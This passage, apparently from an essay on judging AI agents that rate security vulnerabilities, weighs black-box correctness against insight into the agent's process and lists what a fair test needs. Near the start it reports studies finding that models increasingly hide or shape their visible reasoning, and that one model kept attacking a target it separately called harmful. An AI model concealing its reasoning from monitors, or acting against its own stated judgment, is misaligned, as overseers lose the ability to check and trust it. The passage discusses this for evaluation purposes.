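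This reassurance may not last. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. A newer model might therefore trace the path correctly and write nothing about it, or write a convincing account that played no part in its rating.

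A log of the agent's database queries is more reliable, because a key can't have influenced the agent's rating if the agent never looked it up and had no other information about it.

A model's stated risk judgment may not guide its actions. For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed a test with Claude Mythos 5. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

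### Whether correct ratings are enough

A security team might reasonably not care how an agent produces its ratings. If the ratings are correct and stay the same when they should, the team can fix the right machines. London (2019) takes a similar position in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, arguing that showing that a treatment or a program works can matter more than being able to explain it. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

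This is largely right for ratings in a familiar environment. Contextual judgment means giving ratings that change with the relevant facts, so it doesn't require any particular process inside the model. MulVAL applies fixed rules without understanding anything, yet its results change correctly when someone moves the deployment key. Many findings in the cloud study were also simple. The most common deciding fact was that a resource was unattached or otherwise unused. An agent that always lowers such ratings may be as useful as one that reasons about each case. If a company regularly checks a sample of the agent's ratings, including the low ones, and finds few errors, it has good reason to keep using the agent.

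Stability is weaker evidence than correctness, because it is easy to produce artificially. A developer can set a model to pick its most likely next word every time, as Levi and colleagues did, which makes answers to identical prompts much more consistent. The cloud agent reuses its earlier result if a finding's inputs haven't changed. Both are sensible choices, but neither shows that the rating would stay the same under different wording or respond to a new fact. Al Haddad and colleagues left some randomness in and asked each question three times, which gives a better idea of how much a model's answers vary.

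The argument is harder to defend when the environment changes. Aspirin works for most people because human bodies are much alike, while company networks differ in ways that matter for each rating. Suppose the shop's agent has learned to lower the rating of every internal machine. Its ratings are accurate for years because none of those machines gives access to anything important. Then the programmers set up the build server and give it the key. The agent will rate the new server too low, and nobody could predict this from its excellent record, which includes no internal machine with that kind of access.

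Attackers make such errors more harmful. An attacker who finds that companies neglect their internal build servers can concentrate on those servers, whereas a disease doesn't seek out the patients whom a diagnostic program tends to miss. An agent that is wrong about 2% of machines could therefore be wrong about far more than 2% of the machines that attackers use.

How an agent produces its ratings matters mainly because it affects how accurate they will be in cases nobody has checked. A team can get some evidence of this without looking inside the model, by testing the agent's ratings on contrast sets and in unfamiliar environments. A company with a stable network and regular checks needs less of that evidence than one that has just bought a competitor and connected the two networks.

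### What a fair test needs to know

To mark an agent's ratings fairly, a tester needs to know the following about the environment and the test itself:

- **The machines and their software**, with the date of the records, so that an outdated entry doesn't count as the agent's mistake.
- **Who can connect to each machine**, and through which controls, with some confirmation that the controls work.
- **What each machine can open**, including keys, passwords and trusted connections. The build server's correct rating depends on this.
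- **What a compromise would cost**, from somebody responsible for the system. Scanners can't supply this.
- **Where the attacker starts**, for example on the internet or on an employee's laptop.
- **The flaw's general severity and any evidence of exploitation**, as of the same date for the agent and the people who mark it.
- **Independent ratings from several people who know the systems**, made before they see the agent's, with a record of where they disagree.
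- **What the agent could look up and what it did look up**, so that the tester can separate missing information from poor judgment.
- **The results of repeated runs**, with ratings that were too high and too low counted separately.

Most of this information would also help an attacker, so companies have good reason to keep it private. Al Haddad and colleagues warn that analysts may hesitate to send infrastructure details to an outside AI company, which might keep or reveal them. Levi and colleagues cite privacy rules as one reason to build models small enough to run on a company's own computers.

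Masking is a partial solution. The bank let Meulien use real records after changing names and other identifying details while keeping the links between flaws, servers and owners. Masking could in principle also work for connections and keys, since an agent can trace a path between two machines without knowing their real names. Asset value is harder to mask because it depends on what a system does for the business, and a description detailed enough for an agent to judge that value may also identify the company.
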